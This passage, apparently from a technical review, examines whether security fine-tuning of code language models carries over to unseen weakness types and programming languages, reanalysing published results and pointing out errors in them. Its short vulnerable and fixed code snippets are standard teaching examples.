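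A larger test set can still cover very few types. With 140 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about 8 percentage points either way. That is reasonably precise for tasks like these, but if they all come from three weakness types, a conclusion about types in general is based on only three observations. Suppose the gains on the three types are 25, 10 and 1 points. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 12.1, so the standard error is 12.1/√3, or 7.0. With three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 12 ± 30, or from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 42. Adding another 140 tasks from the same types would hardly narrow this range, but spreading the original 140 over 20 types probably would. The calculation also assumes that researchers picked the types at random, but in practice they may choose types that are easy to test.

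An overall score is harder to interpret when the test set has an uneven mix of weakness types. Adnan and colleagues tested on 342 Python functions, but 54% of them contain SQL injection, so the overall score depends mostly on that one type. Reporting each type separately, or giving every type equal weight in the average, would avoid this.

### Controls

To measure transfer, researchers first need to know how the same model scored on the same held-out tasks before security training, because it may already avoid many of the flaws. If it avoided them on 84% of tasks before training, a rate of 85% afterward is little evidence of transfer.

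They should also test the untrained model with a reminder in the prompt to write secure code. If it does as well as the trained model, training has usefully removed the need for the reminder but hasn't made the code any safer than the reminder would. Wang and colleagues include this control in SecPI's main results. They also show why the comparison needs both the secure share and the correct-and-secure rate. When they added security instructions to ordinary programming problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 6.2 percentage points fewer. A trained model could therefore have a higher correct-and-secure rate than a reminded one because more of its programs work, even if it is no better at avoiding security flaws.

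The remaining control is a copy of the model trained for just as long on ordinary code. It shows how much of the gain comes only from better programming or familiarity with the answer format. For a method like SecPI, the control could be trained on the same teacher's solutions to the same tasks, written without the security prompt. For reinforcement learning, it could be trained on the same tasks for the same number of updates, with rewards only for passing functional tests.

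Suppose the correct-and-secure rate on held-out types is 40% for the untrained model, 49% for the untrained model with a reminder, 47% after ordinary training and 55% after security training. Security training raises the rate by 15 points, but ordinary training alone raises it by 7, so the security content accounts for the other 8. The security-trained model is only 6 points ahead of the untrained model with a reminder.

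## Results on held-out weakness types

The experiments below use short, self-contained tasks, and none trains with a security reward. Most use supervised fine-tuning on secure examples. Tree-like Self-Play uses preference training, and one study edits model parameters directly. The results range from no transfer to clear gains on flaws very unlike those in training, but in several cases where security improved, the models produced working code less often.

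### Training on example fixes

SafeCoder, the supervised method that applies its loss only to the tokens a fix changes, gives the clearest negative result. He et al. searched more than 145 million GitHub commits and kept 465 vulnerability fixes, which cover 23 weakness types in six languages. Adding an older dataset that covers nine types brought the total to 1,268 examples and 25 types. To test a model, they had it write 100 programs for each scenario and checked them for vulnerabilities with CodeQL. They didn't run the programs, so a score is the share of programs judged secure among those that parsed or compiled, whether or not they worked.

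They compared each SafeCoder model with a copy that had the same ordinary instruction tuning but no security data. This is the control that separates security content from general practice at programming. For four models, they also tested weakness types missing from the training list, an exact-number split:

| Model | Secure code on covered types, without → with SafeCoder | Secure code on other types, without → with SafeCoder |
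|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 61.4% → 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 49.3% → 50.4% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% → 90.9% | 63.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 57.7% → 67.4% |

SafeCoder's average gain is 25.3 points on weakness types covered in training and 1.6 points on the others. Only Mistral-7B improved much on types outside the training set. He et al. conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly across weakness types, and they leave the problem to future work.

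Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They trained two models on the older nine-type dataset alone and tested them on the full set of 60 scenarios, 42 of which they had written to match the newly collected fixes. StarCoder-1B scored 74.1%, compared with 62.9% with no security data and 92.1% with all the security data. Phi-2 scored 69.2%, slightly below its 69.9% with no security data. If Phi-2 improved at all on the nine types, it must have become slightly worse on the remaining scenarios.

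Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, tested SafeCoder on a wider range of types. They took the released SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B and ran them on 93 scenarios covering 44 weakness types, again with CodeQL as the checker. Overall, the secure share rose from 47.6% to 60.6% for CodeLlama and from 51.5% to 60.4% for Mistral, which looks like a broad improvement. But SafeCoder had trained on only 20 of the 44 types. With equal weight for each type, the averages are:

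| Model | 20 types SafeCoder trained on | 24 types it did not train on |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.9% → 67.4% | 50.2% → 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% → 64.3% | 55.9% → 52.0% |

So the overall rise came from the covered types. Mistral's gain on unseen types in the earlier test didn't recur on this larger set, although the two tests used different baselines. Li and colleagues compared SafeCoder with the pretrained models, not with ordinarily tuned copies.

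The flat averages hide large changes in both directions. Of the 24 uncovered types, 12 improved for CodeLlama and 12 got worse. For Mistral, 10 improved and 14 got worse. A few of them show how poorly the changes line up with any simple idea of similarity:

| Type outside SafeCoder's training list | CodeLlama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked array index (CWE-129) | 25% → 48.5% | 26% → 64% |
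| Access past the end of a buffer (CWE-788) | 87% → 93% | 74% → 87% |
| Copying into a buffer without checking size (CWE-120) | 77% → 47.5% | 58% → 80.5% |
| Missing end marker on a string (CWE-170) | 59% → 14% | 68% → 27% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 14.5% → 7.5% | 8.5% → 4% |
| Outsider controls the format string (CWE-134) | 27% → 0% | 91% → 1% |

The first two rows fit the similarity view. SafeCoder's training data include out-of-bounds reads and writes, and the check that prevents those also prevents a bad array index. But unchecked copying is just as close to the training data, and CodeLlama got much worse at it while Mistral improved. The similarity view would also predict improvement on log injection, since the training list includes several flaws that a program avoids by neutralising special characters, but both models got worse at it. Each type has only about two scenarios, though,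 so a single prompt can produce swings of this size, and no individual row is strong evidence.

The format-string row also shows why the missing control matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on their own data in two ways, and all the resulting models scored 3% or less on format strings. SafeCoder's security examples therefore probably did not cause the collapse. The cause could be something common to all the fine-tuning, perhaps the style of code that instruction data encourage.

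Secure-Instruct is a supervised method that trains on data generated by a language model. The larger of its two datasets has 15,600 secure programs, generated from MITRE's descriptions of 44 weakness types. On the 24 types that SafeCoder didn't cover, CodeLlama trained on this dataset averaged 66.7%, compared with 50.2% for the pretrained model. The 44 types in the training data appear to be the same 44 that the benchmark tests, so the result doesn't show whether training carries over to new types, although Li and colleagues present it as strong generalisation across a broader range of types. Covering a type in training didn't guarantee a large improvement either, since Mistral rose only from 55.9% to 57.3% on the same 24 types.

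The pattern view therefore best fits the results for training on the changed tokens of a fix. On most of the models tested, the average gain on weakness types outside the training list is close to zero or negative. This evidence comes from only two tests on overlapping sets of models, none larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Training on written reasoning

SecPI also uses supervised fine-tuning, but its models learn to imitate a teacher model's security analysis as well as its finished code. The teacher was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues had a language model pick the 1,327 training problems, all in Python, from KodCode, a general collection of programming problems. These are ordinary exercises, which limits the kinds of flaws they cover. Uncontrolled recursion is the most common, followed by path traversal, and excessive memory allocation is also among the top five.

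For the held-out test, Wang and colleagues sorted weakness types by hand into an injection group of 27 and a memory-safety group of 15. They trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose labels all fell in one group and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other, then swapped the groups and repeated the experiment. This is a far split, and CWEval's exploit tests check security more directly than CodeQL does.

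The published table of results contains an error. For the model trained on injection and tested on memory safety, it gives a correct-and-secure rate of 73.3% and a secure share of 51.3%. These can't both be right, because

correct-and-secure rate = share of programs that work × secure share of those

and the product can't exceed the second factor. The reverse direction has the same problem, with 89.3% and 68.8%. The values for the two measures have most likely changed places, while the gains printed next to them are in the right rows. One can check this by working out how much working code each reading implies for the untrained model. If only the values moved, it solved about 90% of the memory-safety tasks and 88% of the injection tasks, close to the 84% implied by its scores on all of CWEval. If the gains moved as well, the figures would be 39% and 46%, which are far too low. The corrected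 results are:

| Trained on → tested on | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share | Working code (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection → memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% | 47.3% → 73.3% | 90% → 70% |
| Memory safety → injection | 44.0% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 89.3% | 88% → 77% |

The abstract reports the first gain as 9.9 points, but the table lists 8.9. Either is a substantial gain on flaws deliberately excluded from the training problems.

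The last column shows that the gain on memory-safety tasks comes more from fewer insecure programs than from more secure ones. Out of 100 attempts, the untrained model produced about 47 programs that worked but were insecure, and the trained model about 19. Secure working programs rose only from 42 to 51. On balance, about 9 of the 28 insecure programs were replaced by secure ones, and the other 19 by programs that don't work. The reverse direction looks better, with 25 more secure programs and 11 fewer working ones.

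These results favour the habit view more than any other results on short tasks. Learning only to escape special characters in Python would not teach a model to check the length of a buffer. But a model that had learned to identify which weakness types might apply could use its existing knowledge to recognise the risk of a buffer overflow and guard against it.

However, the two groups are not fully separate. The injection group includes CWE-20, improper input validation, a broad category that covers some of the checks needed to avoid memory errors. It also includes format strings and the use of dangerous functions, both of which can corrupt memory in C. The memory-safety group includes infinite loops and allocation without limits, which can exhaust a machine's resources without any invalid memory access. Some of the transfer could therefore come from a general habit of checking input, which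 would fit the similarity view. This explains the transfer from memory-safety training to injection weaknesses less well. That direction produced the larger gain, even though memory-safety training problems in Python must mostly concern things like allocation limits, integer handling and loops, since Python programmers rarely manage buffers themselves.

The written analyses could also have exposed the models to held-out types. Wang and colleagues selected the training problems by label, and their description of the split doesn't mention removing analyses that discuss a held-out type.

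A test they ran for another purpose suggests that the flaws in the training problems matter less than one might expect. They built a dataset of the same size from KodCode problems that the classifier had labeled irrelevant to security, and had the teacher answer them under the same security prompt. Training on this dataset raised the secure share on CWEval from 57.5% to 83.4%, close to the 87.5% from the original data. The correct-and-secure rate rose by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0 with the original data. When they used competition-style puzzles instead, the secure share rose by only 7.5 points and the correct-and-secure rate fell by 2.3.

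The first of these results is hard to explain on the pattern view, because most of the problems had no security fix for the model to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical problems, which use real libraries, still give the teacher something sensible to reason about, while on self-contained puzzles it mostly invents risks. Because the analyses could mention any weakness type, this is not a second held-out test, but it is evidence that a model can learn a general routine from unpromising material.

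The published split compares each trained model only with the untrained model under a standard prompt. Adding a comparison with the untrained model given a security reminder would make the injection result easier to judge. Across all of CWEval, a generic reminder raised the untrained model's correct-and-secure rate by 5.9 points, and the longer prompt that SecPI's teacher received raised it by 12.5. The 8.9-point gain on memory safety lies between these two, so a good prompt might achieve part of the gain that training produced on held-out types.

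In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues counted how often QwQ 32B's reasoning contained a keyword for the weakness type that a task was meant to provoke. On CWEval, this rose from 14.5% to 51.8% after training on the full dataset, while the share of analyses with any security term reached 100%. The same count on the split models would show whether a model trained on injection had started to look for memory errors by name or wrote safer code for some other reason. The second possibility seems worth taking seriously because the trained model's working programs were secure far more often than its reasoning named the relevant flaw, although keyword matching will miss some valid analyses.

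### Training at risky choices

Tree-like Self-Play, the preference method that compares secure code with the model's own continuation at each risk node, covers many more weakness types. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over all the risk nodes in a program:

loss for one program = (1/K) · Σ log(1 + exp(−zₖ))

K is the number of nodes. Each term in the sum is the DPO loss at one node, where z is the bracket in the DPO formula multiplied by its constant, here called λ.

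Suppose a C function has two risk nodes, one of them just before the name of a copying function. At that node, the model chose `strncpy` with probability 0.4 and `strcpy` with probability 0.6 before training, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. If the rest of each continuation is as likely as before and the constant λ is 0.1, then z is 0.1 × (0.693 + 1.099) = 0.179, and the loss at that node falls from 0.693 to 0.608. If nothing has changed at the other node, the loss for the whole program is the average of the two, 0.650. Because the loss is averaged over nodes, a function with ten risky choices counts no more than a function with one, and each of the ten gets a tenth of the weight.

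The training data come from DiverseVul, a collection of vulnerable and corrected C and C++ functions. To test transfer, Chen and colleagues trained on 110 weakness types and counted the flaws that a language-model judge found in the output for unseen types. They compared their method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on secure code and with a simpler form of self-play that has no risk nodes. They also tested general programming ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems:

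| Model | Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Simple self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Flaws on unseen types | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| | HumanEval solved | 34.5% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Flaws on unseen types | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| | HumanEval solved | 51.6% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Flaws on unseen types | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |
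| | HumanEval solved | 49.8% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 55.3% |

Every model produced the fewest flaws when trained with Tree-like Self-Play. Supervised security training nearly doubled the number of flaws Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced on unseen weakness types, from 30 to 58. Chen and colleagues attribute this increase to overfitting. They argue that the supervised model memorised particular fixes, while their own method taught abstract principles.

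The HumanEval scores suggest another explanation, that some models had fewer flaws because they wrote less code. For both Qwen models, the versions that solved more problems also had more flaws, except that Tree-like Self-Play did slightly better than the untrained model on both measures. A jump from 52% to 73% on Python problems after training on secure C code is surprising. It may mean that the untrained model often gave incomplete or badly formatted answers, and incomplete code has fewer places for a flaw. The security test didn't check whether the code worked or adjust for how much each model wrote, so it can't distinguish a model that avoids flaws from one that writes less. CodeLlama's programming scores barely changed, so its drop from 64 flaws to 34 is more convincing.

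The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues give the reduction in flaws on unseen types as 24.5% in one place and 32% in another. The first figure matches the average reduction from the untrained models across CodeLlama (47%) and the two Qwen models (13% to 14%). The second matches CodeLlama's reduction from the supervised version, from 50 flaws to 34 with their method. Elsewhere they compare 27 with 50 for CodeLlama, but 27 is the number of files with a flaw, so the 50 flaws should be compared with 34.

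The descriptions of the test set also conflict. In one, it consists of 150 samples from 40 weakness types that were absent from training. This fits DiverseVul, whose 150 types would split into 110 for training and 40 for testing. In the other, it covers the 40 types in CodeQL's standard benchmark, chosen because they are widely regarded as critical. Such well-known types would probably also appear among the 110 training types, so part of the test would not measure transfer to new types.

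If the first description is right, CodeLlama's code contained a flaw in 51 of 150 samples before training and 27 of 150 after, a difference too large to put down to chance. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the count fell from 26 to 21, which could easily be chance. Even the CodeLlama result doesn't clearly favour the habit view over the similarity view, because most flaws have a close relative among the 110 training types, and the 40 held-out types differ from the rest only in their identifying numbers.

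Tree-like Self-Play did better where a risky choice and its consequence are close together, which gives the similarity view some support, although these results aren't restricted to held-out types. Compared with simple self-play, it cut cross-site scripting flaws from 36 to 16 and unchecked return values from 12 to none, but use after free rose from 3 to 7 and out-of-bounds reads from 11 to 16.

### Editing and steering

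Model editing is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to preference training, since each edit pushes the model toward an example fix. Sun and colleagues made their edits with an older dataset that SafeCoder also used, which has 710 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions covering nine weakness types. They then tested six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 29 prompts covering 17 other weakness types. They used three settings for output randomness and checked the generated code with CodeQL.

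They compared three editing methods with CoSec, which leaves the main model alone and uses a second, security-trained model to influence each token as it writes. Averaged over the six models and three settings, the changes in secure share were:

| Method | Nine types used for the edits | 17 other types |
|---|---|---|
| DINM | +7.5 points | +3.5 points |
| UltraEdit | +4.5 points | +3.5 points |
| DEFER* | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
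| CoSec (no edit) | +0.6 points | +2.5 points |

DINM kept about half of its gain on new weakness types. UltraEdit seems to have kept more on average, but nearly all of its gain came from two of the six models, CodeGen-6B (15.5 points) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (7.6 points). The other four changed by about a point or less.

Those two models also lost much of their ability to program. At the most random setting, UltraEdit raised CodeGen's secure share on unseen types from 54.9% to 78.9%, but the share of HumanEval problems the model solved fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. DINM raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's secure share on unseen types from 53.1% to 64.0% at that setting and cut its HumanEval score from 24.0% to 6.3%. Sun and colleagues didn't measure the correct-and-secure rate on the 17 unseen types, so these gains are weak evidence of transfer.

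They did develop a remedy. SafeEdit follows UltraEdit with training on ordinary programming tasks, plus a penalty for moving the edited parameters:

loss = ordinary training loss + μ · ‖edited parameters now − their values after editing‖²

With this addition, LLaMA-3.2-3B improved on unseen types from 49.3% to 54.8% and also solved more HumanEval problems than the original model. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained only 0.7 points on unseen types. The edits' contribution to these gains is unclear. In the SafeCoder experiments, ordinary instruction tuning without any security data raised CodeLlama's secure share from 57.0% to 66.6%, so SafeEdit's gain on the smaller model may be due to its programming data. Testing a copy of the model with the programming data but no edits on the same 29 prompts would show how much the edits added.

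The split also separates weakness types that are closely related. Sun and colleagues checked that the two sets shared no CWE numbers or CodeQL rules and that the prompts differed in meaning. But the edited types include out-of-bounds reads and writes, and the unseen types include CWE-119, the class that contains both. SQL injection is in one set, and XPath injection, which manipulates a query over an XML document in the same way, is in the other. A modest gain on the unseen types is therefore compatible with the similarity view and gives little support to the habit view, particularly since most of the gain disappears in four of the six models under one method.

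Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, combined supervised fine-tuning with steering during generation. They reasoned that information about vulnerabilities is often easier to detect in a model's middle layers than in its last one, so they trained a small analyser on several upper layers to score secure code above its vulnerable counterpart. The model itself learned from the secure examples at the same time. They tested transfer on 12 scenarios covering four weakness types excluded from training. They report that the share of secure code stayed high in these scenarios for all five of their models, and that the older method SVEN dropped more on some models, such as DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

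This could be taken as support for the habit view, but the training may have had little to do with it. Besides the analyser, DeepGuard keeps a running tally for every token in the vocabulary. The tally goes up when the token appears in a secure training program and down when it appears in a vulnerable one. During generation, the system adjusts the model's score for each token by

adjustment = (1 − s) · tally / largest tally

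where s is the analyser's security rating of the prompt, from 0 to 1, and the largest tally is taken without its sign. In one command-injection example, this made `subprocess` more likely, since it offers a safer way to run a command, and made the `f` that opens a Python formatted string less likely.

Huang and colleagues also tested their trained version of Seed-Coder-8B without steering on the weakness types covered in training. It produced secure code 72.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the untrained model and 93.2% for the trained version with steering. Changing this model's parameters therefore made no visible difference to security even on the types covered in training, so any gain on the held-out types probably came from steering too.

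A list of favoured and disfavoured tokens can carry over to new weakness types even if the model hasn't learned any principle. Formatted strings are a common way to paste outside text into commands, database queries and web pages, so discouraging them helps with all three, but it also discourages their harmless uses. On HumanEval, the trained Seed-Coder-8B solved 79.6% of problems without steering and 72.1% with it. The test had only three scenarios per held-out type, so it provides little evidence about flaws that can't be recognised from a single token.

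Security can improve by a few points on new types without any change to the model. RESCUE, the system by Shi and Zhang that adds security guidelines and examples to the prompt, gained 3.9 points on average on types missing from its knowledge base. The models and tasks differ, so only the rough sizes of the gains can be compared. RESCUE gained more than SafeCoder did outside its training list and about as much as the better editing methods, without their damage to programming ability. SecPI gained much more, 8.9 and 24.8 points, on a measure that requires the code to work.

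## Results across programming languages

How well security training carries over to a new programming language should depend on the flaw, because some flaws are the same mistake in every language and others hardly exist in the language the model trained on.

### Which flaws languages share

SQL injection is the same mistake in Go as in the Python lookup function shown earlier, and the fix is again to pass the name separately from the command:

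```go
// vulnerable
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

// secure
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", name)
```

Go's function has a different name, and some Go database drivers expect `$1` instead of the question mark. A model that has learned from Python to keep outside text out of the command needs only these details to do the same in Go, and it probably learned them in pretraining.

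Use after free (CWE-416) is at the other extreme. This C function has the flaw:

```c
void log_out(struct session *s) {
    free(s->user);
    printf("%s logged out\n", s->user);
}
```

The first line frees the memory that holds the user's name, and the second still reads from it. By then the program may have stored something else there, such as another user's password, which would appear in the output. Swapping the two lines removes the flaw. Ordinary Python code can't contain this mistake, because Python releases an object's memory only when nothing refers to it. Security training that uses only Python programs therefore gives a model no practice in avoiding it. The nearest equivalent in Python is reading from a file after closing it, which raises an error.

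Many flaws fall between these two:

| Flaw | Where it occurs | What differs between languages |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, command injection, path traversal | All the languages discussed here | Mostly function names and syntax |
| Cross-site scripting | Any language that produces web pages | In C, the programmer must also manage the memory for the escaped text |
| Careless checking of signed tokens | Any language with a token library | Some libraries prevent the mistake by default |
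| Running outside text as program code | Python, JavaScript, Ruby | C and Go have no built-in function for this |
| Integer overflow | C, C++, Go | Python's integers grow as needed |
| Buffer overflow, use after free | C, C++ | The other languages normally manage memory themselves |

A lesson from Python about preventing cross-site scripting can be right but incomplete in C. In Python, `html.escape(name)` makes a user's name safe to display. In C, the programmer usually has to write the escaping code and allow for the text getting longer. For example, `<b>` has three characters, but `&lt;b&gt;` has nine. If the program reserved space only for the original name, escaping it would cause a buffer overflow.

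Wang and colleagues give an example in which QwQ 32B, after SecPI training on only Python problems, avoided both a buffer overflow and cross-site scripting when writing a welcome message program in C. Its reasoning first covered buffer sizes, then returned to the task description and included cross-site scripting because a browser would display the message. The program went through the name twice, first to calculate the escaped length and then to write the text.

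In a second C example, the function had to read a file from a given folder. The untrained model's reasoning dealt only with memory management, and its code let `../` lead out of the folder. The trained model rejected names containing slashes and checked that the file's full path began with the folder's path. This is the right principle, but the check has a small gap. If the permitted folder is `/srv/files`, a link inside it to a file in `/srv/files-old` would pass, because that path also begins with `/srv/files`.

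### From Python to C, C++, JavaScript and Go

Wang and colleagues tested transfer between languages by running four SecPI models, all trained by supervised fine-tuning, on the CWEval tasks that are not in Python. The correct-and-secure rate rose for all four, by 14.0 points for QwQ 32B, 6.1 for Qwen 14B-D, 5.3 for Qwen 32B-D and 4.5 for Llama 70B-D.

QwQ gained 14.0 points both outside Python and on CWEval as a whole. The match is probably a coincidence rather than a wrong figure in the table. The other three models' gains outside Python differ from their gains on the whole benchmark, which were 7.2, 7.5 and 8.4 points, and QwQ's secure share rose by 31.0 points outside Python and 30.0 overall. If the match is a coincidence, QwQ gained about as much in Python as elsewhere.

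The size of the Python gain follows from the number of tasks. Peng and colleagues list 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go, plus the 11 extra memory tasks in C. Wang and colleagues dropped one Python task because its test kept exhausting the machine's memory, which leaves 24 in Python and 94 in other languages. If every task has the same weight, then

gain on Python = (118 × gain on all tasks − 94 × gain outside Python) / 24

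For Llama, this is (118 × 8.4 − 94 × 4.5) / 24, or about 24 points. The same calculation for each model gives:

| Model | Gain outside Python | Gain on all tasks | Gain on Python (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 5.3 | 7.2 | 15 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 6.1 | 7.5 | 13 |
| Llama 70B-D | 4.5 | 8.4 | 24 |

On average, the models gained 7.5 points outside Python and about 16 in Python, so a little under half of the gain carried over. All of QwQ's gain carried over, but only about a fifth of Llama's did. The Python figures are rough because each task is worth 4 points, but the three models other than QwQ all gained more in Python than outside it.

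The results are more favourable for the secure share. Among programs that worked, security improved about as much in the new languages as overall. The secure share rose by 31.0, 19.2, 23.7 and 18.5 points outside Python, with the models in the same order, compared with 30.0, 21.8, 21.7 and 18.9 points on all tasks.

The two measures may differ because the models wrote less working code outside Python even before security training. If 80% of programs work and the share of those that are secure rises from 60% to 80%, the correct-and-secure rate goes up by 16 points. If only 50% work, the same rise adds 10 points. Or the models may try to add protection in every language but break the program more often in an unfamiliar one, as could easily happen with escaping in C. The published figures outside Python give gains without starting levels, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

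Both explanations fit the habit view better than the pattern view. Secure Python and C programs for the same task share few tokens, so a model that had only memorised Python fixes should have gained little in C. Written reasoning could make the transfer easier, because an English sentence about putting outside text in a command applies to any language.

The analyses may even have covered flaws that Python programs rarely have. Wang and colleagues mention integer overflow as one of the flaws that can arise in simple training problems, but ordinary Python integers don't overflow, so a warning about it would be useful mainly in languages such as C. If the teacher's analyses contained many such warnings, the training data included information about weaknesses in other languages, even though the code was in Python.

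The figures combine JavaScript, C, C++ and Go, so it is harder to tell how many of these languages the gain reached. The smaller gains could come from JavaScript alone, which resembles Python in many ways. Llama's gain of 4.5 points amounts to about four of the 94 tasks. If all four were in JavaScript, the model would have gained 18 points there and nothing in the other three languages. QwQ's gain of 14.0 points is unlikely to come from JavaScript alone, because it amounts to 13 tasks and would require a gain of 57 points in that language.

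A difference of four tasks could also be due to chance. Suppose Llama did better on eight tasks and worse on four. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation given that all four models improved, but the models shared training problems and test tasks, so their results are not independent.

Most of the tasks also make transfer easier. Peng and colleagues translated a core set of problems between languages, so the C++ and Go tasks largely contain flaws that Python programs can have too. The main exception is the 11 extra C tasks, which make up only 12% of the tasks outside Python. If QwQ had made no progress on any of them, a gain of 16 points on the other 83 would have produced the published 14.0-point gain.

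The earlier experiment with QwQ gives better evidence on flaws that Python lacks. The model trained only on injection problems and then gained 8.9 points on memory-safety tasks. Those training problems were also in Python, while flaws such as buffer overflow occur in C and C++, so for some of the tasks both the weakness type and the language were new. But the memory-safety group doesn't include use after free, which should be the hardest flaw to learn from Python.

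Prompting is a strong baseline for comparison across languages, because an instruction to look for weaknesses doesn't depend on the language used in training. With the prompt that SecPI's teacher received, the untrained Llama gained 5.9 points on all of CWEval, compared with 8.4 from training. Qwen 32B-D gained only 1.2 points from the prompt and 7.2 from training. Wang and colleagues don't report the prompt's effect outside Python, so Llama's 4.5-point gain from training there may be no more than a good prompt would achieve. Training probably has a real advantage for Qwen 32B-D.

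Wang and colleagues also cite a BaxBench task as evidence of transfer to Go. The model had to write a server that adds each message it receives to a log file. The version without SecPI training wrote messages to the file unchanged, while the version with it identified log injection and rejected messages with line breaks. The paper describes the training as "conducted exclusively on Python problems", but this is true only of the security training. To teach the models BaxBench's format, the researchers had first turned some of the training problems into 484 server specifications and combined each with all 14 frameworks, so both versions had already practised writing servers in Go. Because they shared this practice, the difference between them still came from security training in Python, but the example doesn't show how well that training works in a new language without extra training in that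 language.

### From C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction with Tree-like Self-Play, the preference method that trains at risky choices. They trained three models on C and C++ alone. For the test, they took code in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby from SafeCoder's dataset and had GPT-4o turn it into task descriptions. They then counted the flaws in each model's solutions:

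| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Simple self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 |

Taken at face value, the results show that Tree-like Self-Play removed 18% of the untrained model's flaws for CodeLlama, 46% for the larger Qwen model and 56% for the smaller one. The Qwen results look especially strong because the other two methods made security worse. The models also did not lose programming ability compared with their untrained versions. On HumanEval, the larger Qwen model went from 51.6% to 58.9%, and the smaller one from 49.8% to 53.4%.

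The CodeLlama row has a serious problem, however. Chen and colleagues report the same three counts for this model in their separate test in C and C++: 115 untrained, 103 with simple self-play and 94 with Tree-like Self-Play. Two tests with different prompts in different languages are very unlikely to produce three identical counts, so the paper probably reports one set of results in both places.

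The paper's breakdown by weakness type makes it harder to tell which test the counts belong to. The flaws listed for ten weakness types in the C and C++ test add up to 96 for Tree-like Self-Play and 155 for simple self-play, which is more than the supposed totals of 94 and 103. If the breakdown is for CodeLlama and counts each flaw once, those totals can't be the C and C++ results, and the row in the table above may be correct. But the breakdown isn't labeled by model and may combine several.

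If the counts come from the C and C++ test, the CodeLlama row measures improvement in the training languages, not transfer, and the two Qwen rows in the same table might have the same problem. If the counts come from the other four languages, the description of the C and C++ test is wrong, but the table still supports transfer. Until someone resolves this, the table is weak evidence.

Even if the table is correct, it's unclear what checked the code for flaws. Chen and colleagues used CodeQL for their main Python test and a language-model judge for C and C++, but they don't say what they used for the cross-language test. The table reports the number of flaws, as the C and C++ test does, whereas the CodeQL test reports the share of programs that passed. This suggests they used the language model, but the evidence is weak because CodeQL can also analyse all four languages. The paper doesn't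 break the results down by language, and it doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't convert the counts into rates.

Chen and colleagues take the HumanEval scores as evidence that the models can still write correct programs in the tested languages. But HumanEval covers only Python, so models that produce fewer security flaws in Go or Ruby could also be writing less working code in those languages.

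The wording of the prompts could also matter. A C example in the paper asks for a function to "securely decode" data and names the attack it should prevent. If GPT-4o's descriptions contained similar requirements, some of the improvement could come from the model following them more closely rather than from noticing unstated risks.

For their main Python test, Chen and colleagues trained CodeLlama on SafeCoder's data and used 121 prompts from SecurityEval, a benchmark of risky Python tasks. The share of programs that passed CodeQL's checks rose from 55.0% for the untrained model to 75.8% after Tree-like Self-Play. A clearer experiment would give the same prompts to the paper's model trained on C and C++. This would show how much of that 20.8-point gain is possible without any Python in the security training.

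### Training and testing on the same languages

Good results in several languages are not necessarily evidence of transfer. Wu and colleagues trained SecCoderX with reinforcement learning on 24,000 tasks. They picked C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python at random for each task, and they name the same five languages for the evaluation. The model was therefore trained on about 4,800 JavaScript tasks, with a reward for secure solutions. Any improvement in JavaScript could come entirely from those tasks, with no transfer from the other languages.

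Because the language was chosen at random, a proper test would be easy to set up. Researchers could leave JavaScript out of the training, keep the total at 24,000 tasks and compare the result with the original version. Suppose the correct-and-secure rate in JavaScript is 40% before training, 46% after training without JavaScript and 50% after training with it. Six of the ten points gained would then have carried over from the other languages.

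The CWEval test of PurpCode comes closer to showing whether security training with reinforcement learning carries over to other languages. But Wang and colleagues give one combined score for all five languages and no score for the model PurpCode started from, so their results don't show whether it improved outside Python.

SecCoderX's own evaluation may already include a small test on a language outside its training set. CWEval has 19 tasks in Go, which Wu and colleagues do not list as a training language. The CWEval safety rates they report for the untrained and trained models all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 119 (32.77%, for example, is 39 tasks), which suggests that they ran the full benchmark, including Go. Separate Go scores from before and after training would show whether a security reward in five languages helps in a sixth, although with 19 tasks only a large gain would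 be distinguishable from chance.

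## Whether gains survive a different checker

Most security training uses a checker to score the model's attempts or pick its training examples. When the same checker or a similar one also measures the result, a higher score may mean only that the model writes code the checker accepts, so exploit tests give better evidence.

### How a reward can teach the checker

Suppose an analyser's only rule about command injection flags `shell=True`. A model that has to list a folder chosen by a visitor could write any of these lines:

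```python
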